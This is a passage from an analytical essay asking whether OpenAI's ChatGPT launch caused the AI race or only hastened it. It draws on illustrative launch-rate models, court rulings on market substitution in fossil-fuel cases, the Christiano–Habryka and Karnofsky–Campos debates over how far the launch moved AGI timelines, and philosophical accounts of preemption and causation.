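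Anthropic's rate is close to zero by its own account. If Google also needed somebody else to go first, 8% is much too high. Start-ups that relied on OpenAI's models should also be left out if the substitute has to be independent of OpenAI. The table shows how these changes affect the example. The inputs are again all illustrative.

| Assumption | Chance of a launch each month | Average wait | No launch within six months | No launch within a year |
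|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 19% | 5 months | 27% | 7% |
| Every input halved | 10% | 10 months | 53% | 28% |
| Google 2%, Anthropic zero, others as before | 12% | 9 months | 48% | 23% |
| Google 2%, Anthropic and start-ups zero, Meta and Character.AI as before | 7% | 14 months | 65% | 42% |

The longer waits come entirely from changing the assumptions about how willing firms were to launch a chatbot and who counts as independent. None of these changes makes any firm less able to build one.

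A reader may also be unsure whether the firms were restraining one another at all. Suppose the combined launch rate is only 2% a month if they were and the original 19% if they were not, and that the two cases are equally likely. The chance of no launch is then about 58% within six months and about 43% within a year. Averaging the two rates first, to get about 11% a month, would greatly understate the chance of a long wait.

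Dependence can also shorten the wait. A company may hurry because it thinks a rival is nearly ready, as OpenAI reportedly did. In an online argument in 2023, one critic of the AI companies guessed that Anthropic's existence had sped up AI development by three to five months, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have. Google or Meta could have felt the same pressure from rivals, and one nervous firm would have been enough to end the restraint. But the two best-placed rivals had recently chosen to wait, so in autumn 2022 they seem to have been more reluctant to launch first than afraid of being beaten.

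### What simultaneous invention can show

A defender can also appeal to history. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such "multiples" are the normal pattern in science. In his view, many discoveries that seem to have been made by one person would also have been made by others if news of the first had not stopped them. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2012 that most famous inventions also came from several people or teams working at about the same time.

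This work makes it unlikely that OpenAI was the only company that could have built a chatbot like ChatGPT. Once the necessary parts exist and several well-funded groups are working on them, more than one group usually succeeds. But lists of multiples leave out the inventions that nobody duplicated, so they cannot show what share were duplicated. They are also less helpful about dates, because "at about the same time" can mean several years apart. That gap matters little to a historian of science, but it would defeat an argument that depends on months.

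The larger difficulty is that people can discover something long before they decide to release it. Charles Darwin worked out the core of natural selection in the late 1830s and kept it mostly to himself for about twenty years. In June 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing much the same idea. Within weeks, Darwin's friends had arranged for a scientific society to hear both men's work together, and *On the Origin of Species* appeared the following year. Darwin might have gone on waiting without Wallace's letter, so the publication dates alone don't show that the theory was bound to come out in 1858.

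In November 2022, Google and Anthropic were in something like Darwin's position. They had done much of the necessary work and had reasons not to make it public. The history of multiples is therefore good evidence that rivals were able to launch, which was already well supported, but weak evidence that they were about to.

### How courts have tested the same claim

Courts have examined a very similar argument, known as market substitution, in cases about fossil fuels. A company or government agency argues that stopping one mine would achieve nothing because others would supply the same fuel. In the argument's strongest form, "perfect substitution", other suppliers replace every tonne.

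The Tenth Circuit, a United States appeals court, considered perfect substitution in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). E&E News' *Court spurns BLM’s ‘irrational’ approach to climate review* called it the first major decision by a federal appeals court to address the theory directly. The Bureau, which manages federal land, had approved four coal leases in Wyoming that would extend the lives of two mines. Together, the mines produced 230 million tons of coal a year, about a fifth of the country's total. Burning that coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of national emissions in 2008. The Bureau concluded that refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference to emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

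The judges found no evidence beyond the Bureau's own assertions. It had not examined how much coal other mines held, how quickly they could dig it out, or how much more it would cost. It had said that the region's coal was winning customers because it was cheap, and that replacements would be more expensive. Yet it assumed that a higher price would not affect how much coal power stations burned.

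A government forecast that the Bureau relied on suggested otherwise. In its high-cost scenario for 2030, coal cost 52% more than in the main forecast and national coal use was 16% lower. Very roughly, a 10% rise in price went with a 3% fall in use. Most of the demand remained, so a defender of substitution would have been largely right about that scenario. But 16% of national consumption is a lot of coal, and the Bureau had treated the difference as zero.

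The court held that the assumption was unsupported, and irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. It reached this result even though the legal standard is normally very deferential to agencies. The judges did not say how much substitution would have occurred or require the Bureau to use a particular economic model. They ordered it to redo its analysis but left the leases in place. Their decision rules out assuming 100% substitution without evidence, but the true figure could still be 80% or 90%.

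Two years later, the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) in Australia considered Rocky Hill, a proposed mine for coking coal, the kind used to make steel. Over its life, the mine and the burning of its coal would have released at least 37.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. The developer, Gloucester Resources, argued that if the court refused permission, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia instead. The court rejected the argument because the company had not proved it. The court wanted evidence about supply, demand and the price difference between Rocky Hill's coal and the alternatives.

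The court also suggested, as the American court did not, that India or Indonesia might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines too. The substitute's behaviour may therefore depend on whether the first supplier holds back, which is the problem of mutual restraint in another setting. The court did not show that other countries would follow Australia, but it was entitled to reject the company's assumption that they would ignore its decision.

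The court's treatment of existing mines is less satisfactory. Expert witnesses on both sides agreed that mines already open or approved in Australia could meet the likely demand for coking coal. The court used this to reject the claims that production would move abroad and that steelmakers needed Rocky Hill. But if other Australian mines would have replaced Rocky Hill's coal, steelmakers might have burned nearly as much coal anyway. The court said that refusing the mine would prevent a meaningful amount of emissions, but never estimated how much of that reduction would remain after such replacement. It had less need to, because it found that the mine's effects on the landscape and the community were enough to refuse it.

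The court also considered the argument logically flawed, reasoning that an unacceptable harm does not become acceptable because somebody else might cause it. Market data could not settle that claim, since it is about justification, but a person who accepts it can still want to know how large the difference would have been.

The Hague Court of Appeal was more receptive to substitution in *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024). Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, wanted the court to make Shell cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The target included "scope 3" emissions, which for an oil company come mostly from customers burning its products. The judges held that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions but found no basis for imposing a particular percentage. They gave the example of a customer switching from another supplier's coal to Shell's gas, which would raise Shell's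 scope 3 emissions but might lower global emissions.

They also considered what would happen if Shell stopped trading fuel that it buys from other producers. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), nothing would prevent other companies from taking up a similar trade. Substitution could be close to complete in that case, since a barrel of oil that Shell declines to resell still exists and another trader can sell it.

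The Hague Court of Appeal saw the production of new oil and gas differently, and thought it plausible that meeting climate goals would require limits on supply as well as demand. New fields and pipelines cost a lot to build but relatively little to run, so their owners have a reason to keep selling cheap fuel for decades, which makes it harder for cleaner energy to compete. Substitution can therefore be nearly full for one of a company's activities and much weaker for another, though the court did not quantify either.

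### The cases still in progress

The argument has continued in the courts. Wael Sawan, Shell's chief executive, has said that a ruling "would not reduce overall customer demand" for fuels such as petrol, diesel and gas, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). That may be true, but it does not settle how much fuel customers would buy if supplies became scarcer and more expensive. Milieudefensie has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review the law and the reasoning but hear no new evidence. The court's ruling is due in the first half of 2027.

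Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026) accuses Shell of contradicting itself by arguing both that cuts would have no effect, because others would supply the oil and gas, and that cuts would seriously endanger energy security. Milieudefensie is Shell's opponent, so its summary deserves some caution, but the objection is sound. If other companies replaced all the fuel, there should be no shortage. Shell could consistently say that replacement would be slow or incomplete, but then the cuts would have some effect.

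Milieudefensie began a second case against Shell in April 2026, aimed partly at new oil and gas fields. *Background of the Shell litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, explains that the group framed its demands to answer the appeal court's doubts about effectiveness. The demands would stop Shell from meeting a target by selling assets to a company that keeps emitting. The plaintiffs also argue that a company must contribute its fair share whatever others do, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Milieudefensie et al. v. Shell plc*. The case is still pending.

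In Paris, TotalEnergies faced claims under a French law that requires large companies to plan for serious risks arising from their business. The Paris Court of Justice's *Judgment* (2026) records that the company argued, among many other things, that the measures its opponents wanted would be ineffective. Milieudefensie reports that the court rejected this defence. According to an analysis on the legal website Verfassungsblog, the court required the company's plan to cover scope 3 emissions but held that it could not order specific cuts. TotalEnergies (2026) welcomed the decision on cuts, and ESG Today's *TotalEnergies to Appeal Court Ruling Ordering it to Address Climate Risks* reports that it is appealing against the ruling. A court can reject a plea of ineffectiveness without finding that substitution is low, so the ruling does not provide the missing number.

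The latest Australian decision does not either. On 7 October 2026 the High Court of Australia held by three votes to two that a planning authority must consider conditions to limit a coal mine's scope 3 emissions. Verfassungsblog's *scope 3* notes that much of the decision depended on the wording of a state law.

### Putting a number on substitution

Courts have reasons to be strict about the replaceability argument that do not apply to a historical estimate. The NSW Land and Environment Court quoted a Dutch ruling which warned that if each country could excuse itself by pointing to the others, there would be no effective legal remedy for climate change. That is a good reason for a judge to distrust the argument, but it is not evidence that substitution is small. The courts' demand for evidence about the particular substitute still applies to ChatGPT, as does their refusal to treat partial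 substitution as complete.

When a large coal mine closes, the price of coal also tends to rise, which gives other mines a reason to produce more. If OpenAI had kept its chatbot to itself, no price would have changed, and other companies would not have known how many people wanted such a product. This is a reason to expect less substitution than in a commodity market, at least in the first months.

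The rates in the worked example also give a measure of substitution, which is the share of the gap that rivals would have filled. If OpenAI had released no chatbot for a year, then on the original inputs the public would on average have spent a little under five of those twelve months without a comparable one, so rivals would have filled about 60% of the gap. Halving every input lowers the figure to about 40%. Setting Google at 2% and both Anthropic and the start-ups at zero gives about 30%. The claim that OpenAI made no difference needs a figure close to 100%, which would require a rival ready to launch almost at once.

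## What the earlier date changed

If OpenAI only hastened the boom, the harm done by the launch depends on what the earlier date changed. People who worry about AI often measure that harm as time lost before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The most detailed attempt to estimate that time came from an argument in the comments under a blog post, about two months after ChatGPT came out.

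### The $10 billion argument

The post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, was Paul Christiano's January 2023 defence of his own work on RLHF. His main opponent in the dispute over how much RLHF had mattered was Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful rather than safer) as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. He thought it had done this by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's valuation.

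Christiano thought this was far too high. He argued that ChatGPT had such an impact because people had badly underestimated what language models could already do, and that they would have found out sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 appeared. He accepted that the launch could reasonably be called "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", but he would not count money that was coming anyway. He wrote that replaceability was "a huge correction term" and that it would be better to ask how many dollars the launch had brought forward, and by how long.

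He also suspected double counting. One could tell an equally good story about Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI, or the release of GPT-3. If each gets equally generous credit, the effects add up to far more than all the variation in AI investment.

In reply, Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, that such totals varied by about 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products took off. By that estimate, a quarter of the total, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on the success of products like ChatGPT. His $10 billion figure for ChatGPT was 8% to 20% of that amount, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

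Christiano then noticed a point in Habryka's favour. When events are independent, the squares of their effects add up, not the effects themselves, as his objection had assumed. If annual investment typically strays $100 billion from its expected level, a hundred independent events could each have moved it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². Many events can therefore have large effects without double counting. This weakens Christiano's second objection, but not the one about replaceability.

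The least certain input was the $50 billion total for AI investment. Another participant calculated that a large company investing that much would be paying for about 55,000 people, when such companies employed 100,000 to 200,000 in total. He thought $50 billion was more plausible for the major companies together. If so, $10 billion would have been a fifth of their combined AI spending, which makes the claim either much more alarming or much harder to believe.

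Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they converted the extra investment into its effect on when AGI would arrive. On Habryka's broad definition of AI investment, $10 billion was an increase of only 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that an increase of this size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else, he estimated that the whole release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

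Habryka put it at eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending did, and so count for three to five times as much. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's one or two weeks gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also thought that the extra spending would probably attract more, and that there was a small chance the launch had transformed the race. Those two reasons have to account for the rest of his estimate.

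All of these numbers were guesses, made before anyone had investment data for 2023 and before Bing's chatbot or GPT-4 came out. Habryka soon raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading that it had 100 million users, the figure Willison distrusted. Still, a critic who thought the launch did serious harm and a sceptic who thought such claims overblown both gave estimates between one week and four months.

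A defender of OpenAI should be careful with Christiano's low figure of one to four weeks, because he seems to have assumed that GPT-4 would still arrive on time and alert people to AI's progress if ChatGPT had not. The figure therefore fits the baseline in which OpenAI skips only the November launch. A year without any OpenAI chatbot would presumably have changed more.

ChatGPT launched about fifteen weeks before GPT-4. If delaying the product by fifteen weeks would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, then the AGI delay would have been 7% to 27% as long as the product delay. On Habryka's figures, it would have been 50% to 100% as long.

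### Does a later product mean later AI?

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky and Siméon Campos argued about whether a careful AI company does more good than harm, with Anthropic as the obvious example. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and Campos had founded SaferAI, a French organisation that assesses AI risk. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he was not neutral. Campos guessed that Anthropic had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mainly by hurrying OpenAI.

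Karnofsky objected that it was "a big leap" from a product coming out some months early to advanced AI arriving the same number of months early. Campos replied that advanced AI would, if anything, arrive even earlier than that. On this view, earlier success brings earlier investment, more demand for chips and more recruits, and these gains compound, partly because AI helps to build better AI.

Karnofsky did not accept the minimum. OpenAI had released ChatGPT early but had not developed the model behind it any sooner, and he thought the fair comparison was with a world where GPT-4 still arrived on schedule. The companies that mattered most already had plenty of money and would have worked at nearly full speed during the few months in between. He also doubted that the early release could speed up later events by more than the head start itself. Some release was always going to excite investors,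 so if the excitement came three months early, everything after it should come at most three months early.

That last argument holds only if the launch made later events happen earlier without also shortening the time between them. It could have shortened that time if, for example, frightened companies spent more at every stage than they otherwise would have. So Campos could be right in principle, but he gave no evidence that the compounding was that strong.

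This disagreement rests on two models of what investors and talented people respond to. On a calendar model, a boom begins with the first hit product and then grows as fast as people can raise money, change jobs and build data centres. On a capability model, money and talent follow the visible ability of the best system. On this view, GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and profitable if nobody had seen ChatGPT first, so ChatGPT's release date matters little as long as GPT-4 arrives on time.

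An invented example shows how much the two models' estimates differ. Suppose extra spending on AI is $0.5 billion in the first month of the boom and rises by $0.5 billion each month, for a total of $150 billion after two years. Now suppose the first hit comes four months later. On the calendar model, the boom has had only twenty months to grow by the same date, so the total is $105 billion, or $45 billion less. On the capability model, GPT-4 arrives on schedule and spending jumps to where it would have been anyway, so only the first four months' extra spending, $5 billion, is lost.

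Karnofsky expected the truth to lie between the two. He put particular weight on revenue, which depends on how good the product is but also takes time to build. He also pointed to image generators such as Midjourney, which were attracting investors without help from ChatGPT.

### What investors did

Investors noticed the launch. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang (2023) estimated how much of each listed American company's work generative AI could affect. In the weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the more exposed companies outperformed shares in the less exposed ones by about 0.4% a day. This large difference appeared before GPT-4's release, so investors did not wait for the stronger model before reacting.

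But the study measures which companies investors expected to gain from the technology, and gives little evidence of how much money went into developing it. Investors would also have had news to react to if Google had launched first, or if GPT-4 had been the public's first good chatbot. Share prices can therefore show that the launch was a surprise, but not that its date mattered much in the long run.

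Investment totals are more direct evidence on Habryka's $10 billion claim. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, an increase of more than twice Habryka's figure. But total private investment in AI fell that year, so much of the increase may have been money that investors moved from other kinds of AI to systems like ChatGPT. Such a shift would fit Habryka's view that the money would be aimed more directly at AGI, but it would also mean that not all of the money was new.

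The annual totals can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. One very large investment is easier to date. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) described Microsoft's talks to invest up to $10 billion in OpenAI as a move in an AI arms race, but the Wall Street Journal had already reported advanced talks between the two companies in October 2022, before ChatGPT launched. That September, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates had watched OpenAI's newest model answer biology exam questions. Microsoft, the best-informed investor, was responding to what it had seen in private. ChatGPT may have raised the price or settled doubts, but Microsoft would probably have invested heavily without it.

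Combined capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was roughly flat in 2023 and began to climb steeply only in 2024. The four companies planned to spend more than $315 billion in 2025, according to the Wisconsin School of Business. They ended up spending about $410 billion and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of this money goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

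Most of the money arrived when AI models were far better than GPT-3.5 and were earning real revenue, as the capability model predicts. The calendar model can still account for the slow start, since it takes time to order chips and build data centres. On balance the evidence supports Karnofsky's middle position, with the capability model explaining more of the very large sums. If that is right, a delay of a few months would have changed the size of the boom less than Campos feared, provided that somebody released a model as good as GPT-4 on time. Such a release would have been much less certain if OpenAI had kept its chatbots from the public for a year.

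### Whether it mattered who went first

The public could already try BlenderBot 3 and Character.AI, and no race followed, so a free chatbot was not enough to start one. Even a chatbot as good as ChatGPT might have had different effects if another company had launched it, a possibility left out of the argument so far.

If Google had gone first, it would have had no reason to declare a "code red". Microsoft would have been under pressure instead, and it would have turned to OpenAI for a competing product. The two companies might then have raced with their roles reversed. But Google's chatbot would have threatened its own search business, and Google could have released it slowly, a few countries at a time, until a competitor forced it to hurry.

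ChatGPT was unusually threatening to Google because OpenAI's partner, Microsoft, had a search engine and wanted to use it, whereas Character.AI could take only some of people's spare time. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said of Google in February 2023 that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". *DeepMind CEO Called It Wartime When ChatGPT Hit 100 Million Users* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis told the author Sebastian Mallaby "This is wartime" at the end of April, and that he named OpenAI and Microsoft together. A successful chatbot from Anthropic might have alarmed Google less, since Google had bought a stake in Anthropic by early 2023.

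The price could have differed too. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, with a rich partner supplying the computers. A start-up that had to pay for its own computers might have charged from the first day, and far fewer students and office workers would have tried it. Safeguards could have been stricter at Google and, judging by Galactica, looser at Meta. Meta also often published its models. If the first hit had been a model anyone could download, many more companies could have copied it.

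At least one new competitor seems to have entered partly because OpenAI launched first. In February 2023 The Information reported that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left its board in 2018, was recruiting researchers for a rival laboratory as part of a fight against "woke AI". He founded xAI later that year. But he might have done the same if Google had launched first. According to *The ChatGPT Moment*, a personal essay from 2026, he had helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

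In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Anthropic's case for its own existence rests on this claim, so he has an interest in it. But if the claim is even partly true, more than the date would have changed if a different company had launched first.

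The change would not necessarily have been for the better. OpenAI had at least tuned its chatbot on human feedback and tested it with outsiders. In 2023, a LessWrong commenter who thought the company had done more harm than good still guessed that it was better than about 90% of the companies that might have been in its place. A defender could reasonably say that a random substitute would have been worse, but this differs from the replaceability defence because it depends on OpenAI having made a difference.

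### The benefits of an early warning

The launch also brought forward things that many critics of the race wanted. Before ChatGPT, few people outside the field had an opinion about language models. By the summer of 2023, more than a thousand people in technology and research had signed a letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and Altman had testified to the US Senate. In November, the British government held an international summit on AI safety.

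*The ChatGPT Moment* makes a forceful case for these benefits. It argues that without ChatGPT, progress would probably have been slower, but companies and governments would have gone on using AI to score, watch and manage people who had never dealt with it directly. The public would have had no feel for what AI could do until it arrived "like a rogue wave". This is a good argument against a decade of secrecy, but a much weaker one for launching in November 2022 rather than the following summer, because the essay compares the actual world with one in which the public hardly meets AI at all.

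The replaceability argument reduces OpenAI's credit for warning the public as well as its blame for the race. If Google or GPT-4 would have alerted the public by mid-2023 anyway, OpenAI can claim credit only for the months in between. The LessWrong commenter who rated OpenAI above most alternatives gave it no credit for releasing its models, because nearly any company with such an impressive product would have wanted to sell it. Google's and Anthropic's restraint suggests that this claim was too broad, at least for 2022. But a defender who uses replaceability to discount the harm must discount the benefit by the same amount, unless a delay would have affected the two differently.

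Karnofsky suspected that lawmakers follow the calendar model more closely than researchers do. Legislation starts when the public becomes excited or alarmed and then takes however long it takes, while research continues whether or not the public is watching. If so, holding ChatGPT back for four months would have delayed regulation by about four months and AI progress by much less, and someone whose main hope lies in regulation might be glad of the early launch.

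The European Union's AI Act is a rough test of what the earlier date changed. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, contained little about general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for the companies that make them, and negotiators settled the main terms in December. If a rival had launched at the end of April 2023, the launch would still have come just before that vote. A September launch would have fallen in the middle of the final negotiations. Under the most pessimistic of the illustrative assumptions about rivals, a wait of fourteen months, the launch would have come after the deal was done. Some of the results of early attention did not last in any case. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, lasted only until January 2025.

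Habryka expected the opposite political effect. He worried most about the number of companies in the race, more than about a difference of weeks, because he expected regulation to be much harder once both Microsoft and Google had committed to AI. Another participant replied that very large companies often welcome rules they can afford and smaller competitors can't. Both effects are plausible, and neither man could say which was larger.

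Another argument is that slowing AI at one stage makes it speed up later. Christiano called the cause an "overhang". If people keep underestimating what AI can do, companies spend less for a while, then rush once they realise their mistake. He was writing about RLHF, but the reasoning applies equally to a chatbot kept from the public. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of going slowly, partly because he expected most of the effective safety work to be done on later systems much closer to being dangerous.

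Whether he is right depends partly on what limits progress. The LessWrong commenter who thought OpenAI better than most alternatives also described two deliberately extreme cases. If AGI arrives only when computing power becomes cheap enough, an early chatbot gives the world more warning and does no harm. If AGI depends on new ideas and on people's interest in pursuing them, an early success leaves safety researchers with less time than they need. The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second case.

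One reply was that most safety research done before large language models was a dead end, so developing those models sooner brought forward both the start of useful work and the deadline for it. This is a better defence of OpenAI's early bet on language models than of the launch. ChatGPT mostly enlarged the models' audience, since researchers could already study many of them by November 2022.

The quick succession of releases may also have had an effect. Another commenter thought that Google was only about six months from releasing a chatbot, but that a slower sequence might have let people get used to each step without becoming alarmed. ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 all appeared within four months. On this view, the warning was effective largely because of the race, so it is hard to count the race as a harm and the warning as a separate benefit.

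### What a few months are worth

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if companies used it for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend. His argument is a useful yardstick because it shows how much one well-informed person values extra time.

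Christiano's one to four weeks are between 1% and 8% of the one to two years Amodei wants, and Habryka's eight to sixteen weeks are between 8% and 31%. That time could greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so losing even a tenth of it would matter. If each week reduces the risk by the same amount, even the low estimate would make the launch one of the more harmful product decisions a company has made.

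But some weeks are probably more valuable than others. Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months. He now says in an essay that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that the essay compares studying alignment on those models to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, a few extra months with nothing better than GPT-3.5 would have taught safety researchers rather little.

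So it matters when the lost months would have fallen. Suppose the launch moved all later progress forward by two months and changed nothing else. The world would reach each level of AI two months sooner, but would stay just as long at every level after the first. All the lost time would come from the period when models were weak, and on Amodei's view losing it did little harm. Suppose instead that the launch made companies spend more and move faster from then on. The intervals between later models would be shorter too, and some of the lost weeks would come from the period in which he now wants more time. Karnofsky's argument that the effect cannot exceed the head start fits the first case, while Campos's point about compounding and Habryka's worry about a lasting race fit the second.

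Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disagreed that a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, his December 2026 reply to Amodei's follow-up essay, he argued that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. If the world needs ten more years, a loss of eight weeks in 2022 is a tiny part of the shortfall.

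That could make the launch look harmless, but it may also have done harm that can't be measured in weeks. Amodei's plan requires the leading companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and their governments then to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Every additional company determined to win makes such an agreement harder to reach. If the launch brought in competitors who would otherwise have stayed out, it may have reduced the chance of gaining those extra years, which could matter far more than bringing AGI forward by a month. If the same competitors would have followed Google's chatbot a few months later, the launch made little difference to that chance. There is much less evidence about which companies would have entered the race than about which could have launched a chatbot.

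## Whether a waiting substitute cancels causal responsibility

Suppose that without ChatGPT, Google would have launched a comparable chatbot in the spring of 2023 and a race would have followed. Most philosophers who work on causation would say that OpenAI could still have caused the actual race. They usually support this with an example about two children and a bottle.

### Two stones and one bottle

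Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle stood. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, but it fails the but-for test, because Billy's stone would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. Billy's throw fails too, because Suzy's stone would have broken the bottle without him. The test therefore wrongly implies that neither throw was a cause.

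In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that a cause need only stand at the start of a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before. This handles cases where the backup drops out early. It doesn't handle the stones, because even while Suzy's stone is in the air, the breaking doesn't depend on it. If her stone vanished, Billy's would break the bottle. In 2000 Lewis explained causation in terms of influence instead. If Suzy had thrown a heavier stone, or thrown slightly sooner, the bottle would have broken differently or sooner. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference, provided that his stone still arrived second, so on this account Suzy's throw is the cause.

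In *Causes and Explanations*, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl take a different approach, representing a situation with variables and equations that show how each variable depends on others. Roughly, an act is a cause if the outcome depends on it when certain other facts are held fixed, sometimes at values they did not really have. To keep this test from being too easy to pass, they also require that, with the act in place, the outcome still occurs under those imagined changes, even if some of the facts linking the act to the outcome are returned to their actual values.

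The answer depends on which variables the model includes. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) points out that a model containing only the two throws and the broken bottle treats the children identically, so both throws come out as causes. Such a model cannot distinguish two stones that hit together from one that hits first. Adding a variable for whether each stone hits the intact bottle solves this. Billy's stone did not hit it, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. The breaking depends on Billy's throw only if we suppose that Suzy did not throw. But if we also keep the fact that his stone did not hit the intact bottle, the bottle stays whole even though he throws, so his throw fails the further condition.

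### Preemption, overdetermination and the launch

If Google was ready to launch its own chatbot, OpenAI's launch has the same structure. OpenAI released its chatbot first, and the alarm at Google followed from that release, whatever Google had planned for the spring. Lewis's idea of influence gives the same result. If OpenAI had charged for ChatGPT or released it in February, Google's emergency of December 2022 would have been milder or later, or would not have happened. If Google had privately moved its own launch from April to June, the emergency would have happened much as it did.

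The stone-throwing example favours the defence in one respect, because Billy has already thrown and nothing can stop his stone. In November 2022 Google was still holding back its chatbot, partly out of concern for its reputation. If Billy's stone in flight does not stop Suzy from being the cause, a chatbot that Google had not launched certainly does not stop OpenAI from being the cause.

The ChatGPT launch is a case of preemption. It would have been overdetermination if another company had launched a chatbot at about the same time. In a standard example of overdetermination, used by Halpern and Pearl, two arsonists drop matches in different parts of a dry forest, and either match alone would burn down the whole forest. Neither match passes the but-for test, but each is a cause on Halpern and Pearl's definition. Lewis was less sure, because he thought common-sense judgments about such symmetrical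 cases were too uncertain to test a theory against.

The difference between preemption and overdetermination affects who is responsible for the outcome. Two arsonists can share responsibility for a fire, but Billy broke nothing, even though he was keen to. A defender who says several firms were "all responsible" for starting the race treats preemption as overdetermination and spreads responsibility to companies that had released nothing comparable. Overdetermination better describes the race's continuation by the spring of 2023, when Bing's chatbot, GPT-4 and Bard were all out and the race might well have continued if any one of them had been missing.

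A defender might object that OpenAI did not make anyone race, because Google and Microsoft chose to. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss a similar case from the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. One man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken near a forest and starts a small fire. It is about to go out when a second man deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré held that only the second man caused the forest fire. Chockler and Halpern think that whether the first man also caused it depends on what the second man would have done otherwise. If he would have started a fire anyway, the cigarette was not a cause. If he acted only because he saw the small fire, both men's acts were causes.

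On Chockler and Halpern's view, if Google was waiting for somebody else to go first, ChatGPT was a cause of what Google then did. Hart and Honoré's view is more favourable to OpenAI, but it supports a different defence, that the companies that responded are responsible whether or not anyone would have replaced OpenAI. That view is also harder to accept in the case of competitors than in the case of a stranger with a can of oil, since a successful product gives rivals a strong reason to respond.

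### Making something happen sooner

Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later, whereas a rival's chatbot might not have appeared for months. A defender can therefore say that OpenAI only hastened the race and did not cause it. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether hastening an event counts as causing it.

In a 1987 example from Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain soaks a forest in April, lightning storms follow in May and June, and the forest burns in June. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. The rain therefore passes the but-for test for the June fire, but Bennett thought it absurd to say that the rain caused a forest fire when it only delayed one. He accepted, though, that people usually count something that brings an event forward as a cause of it. Killing is the plainest example. Everybody dies, so a murderer only makes a death happen earlier, but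 nobody concludes that he didn't cause it.

Penelope Mackie returned to the puzzle in a 1992 paper on whether rains cause fires. Both the rain and the murderer change the date of an event, so a change of date can't fully explain why only the murderer seems to be a cause. Caroline Touborg proposed in 2018 that people judge something to be a cause only if the event could more easily have failed to happen without it. A murder victim could more easily have survived the day without the murderer, but the forest would have been no more likely to escape burning without the rain, and if anything less likely.

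The launch looks like a cause of the race by Touborg's standard, even if a race was likely anyway. Without ChatGPT, a race would have required another company to overcome its reasons for waiting. A race could therefore have failed to start, at least within a year or two, more easily without ChatGPT than after ChatGPT had millions of users. The launch would stop counting as a cause only if a rival's launch had been just as secure a route to a race, and the evidence about the rivals does not support nearly so strong a claim.

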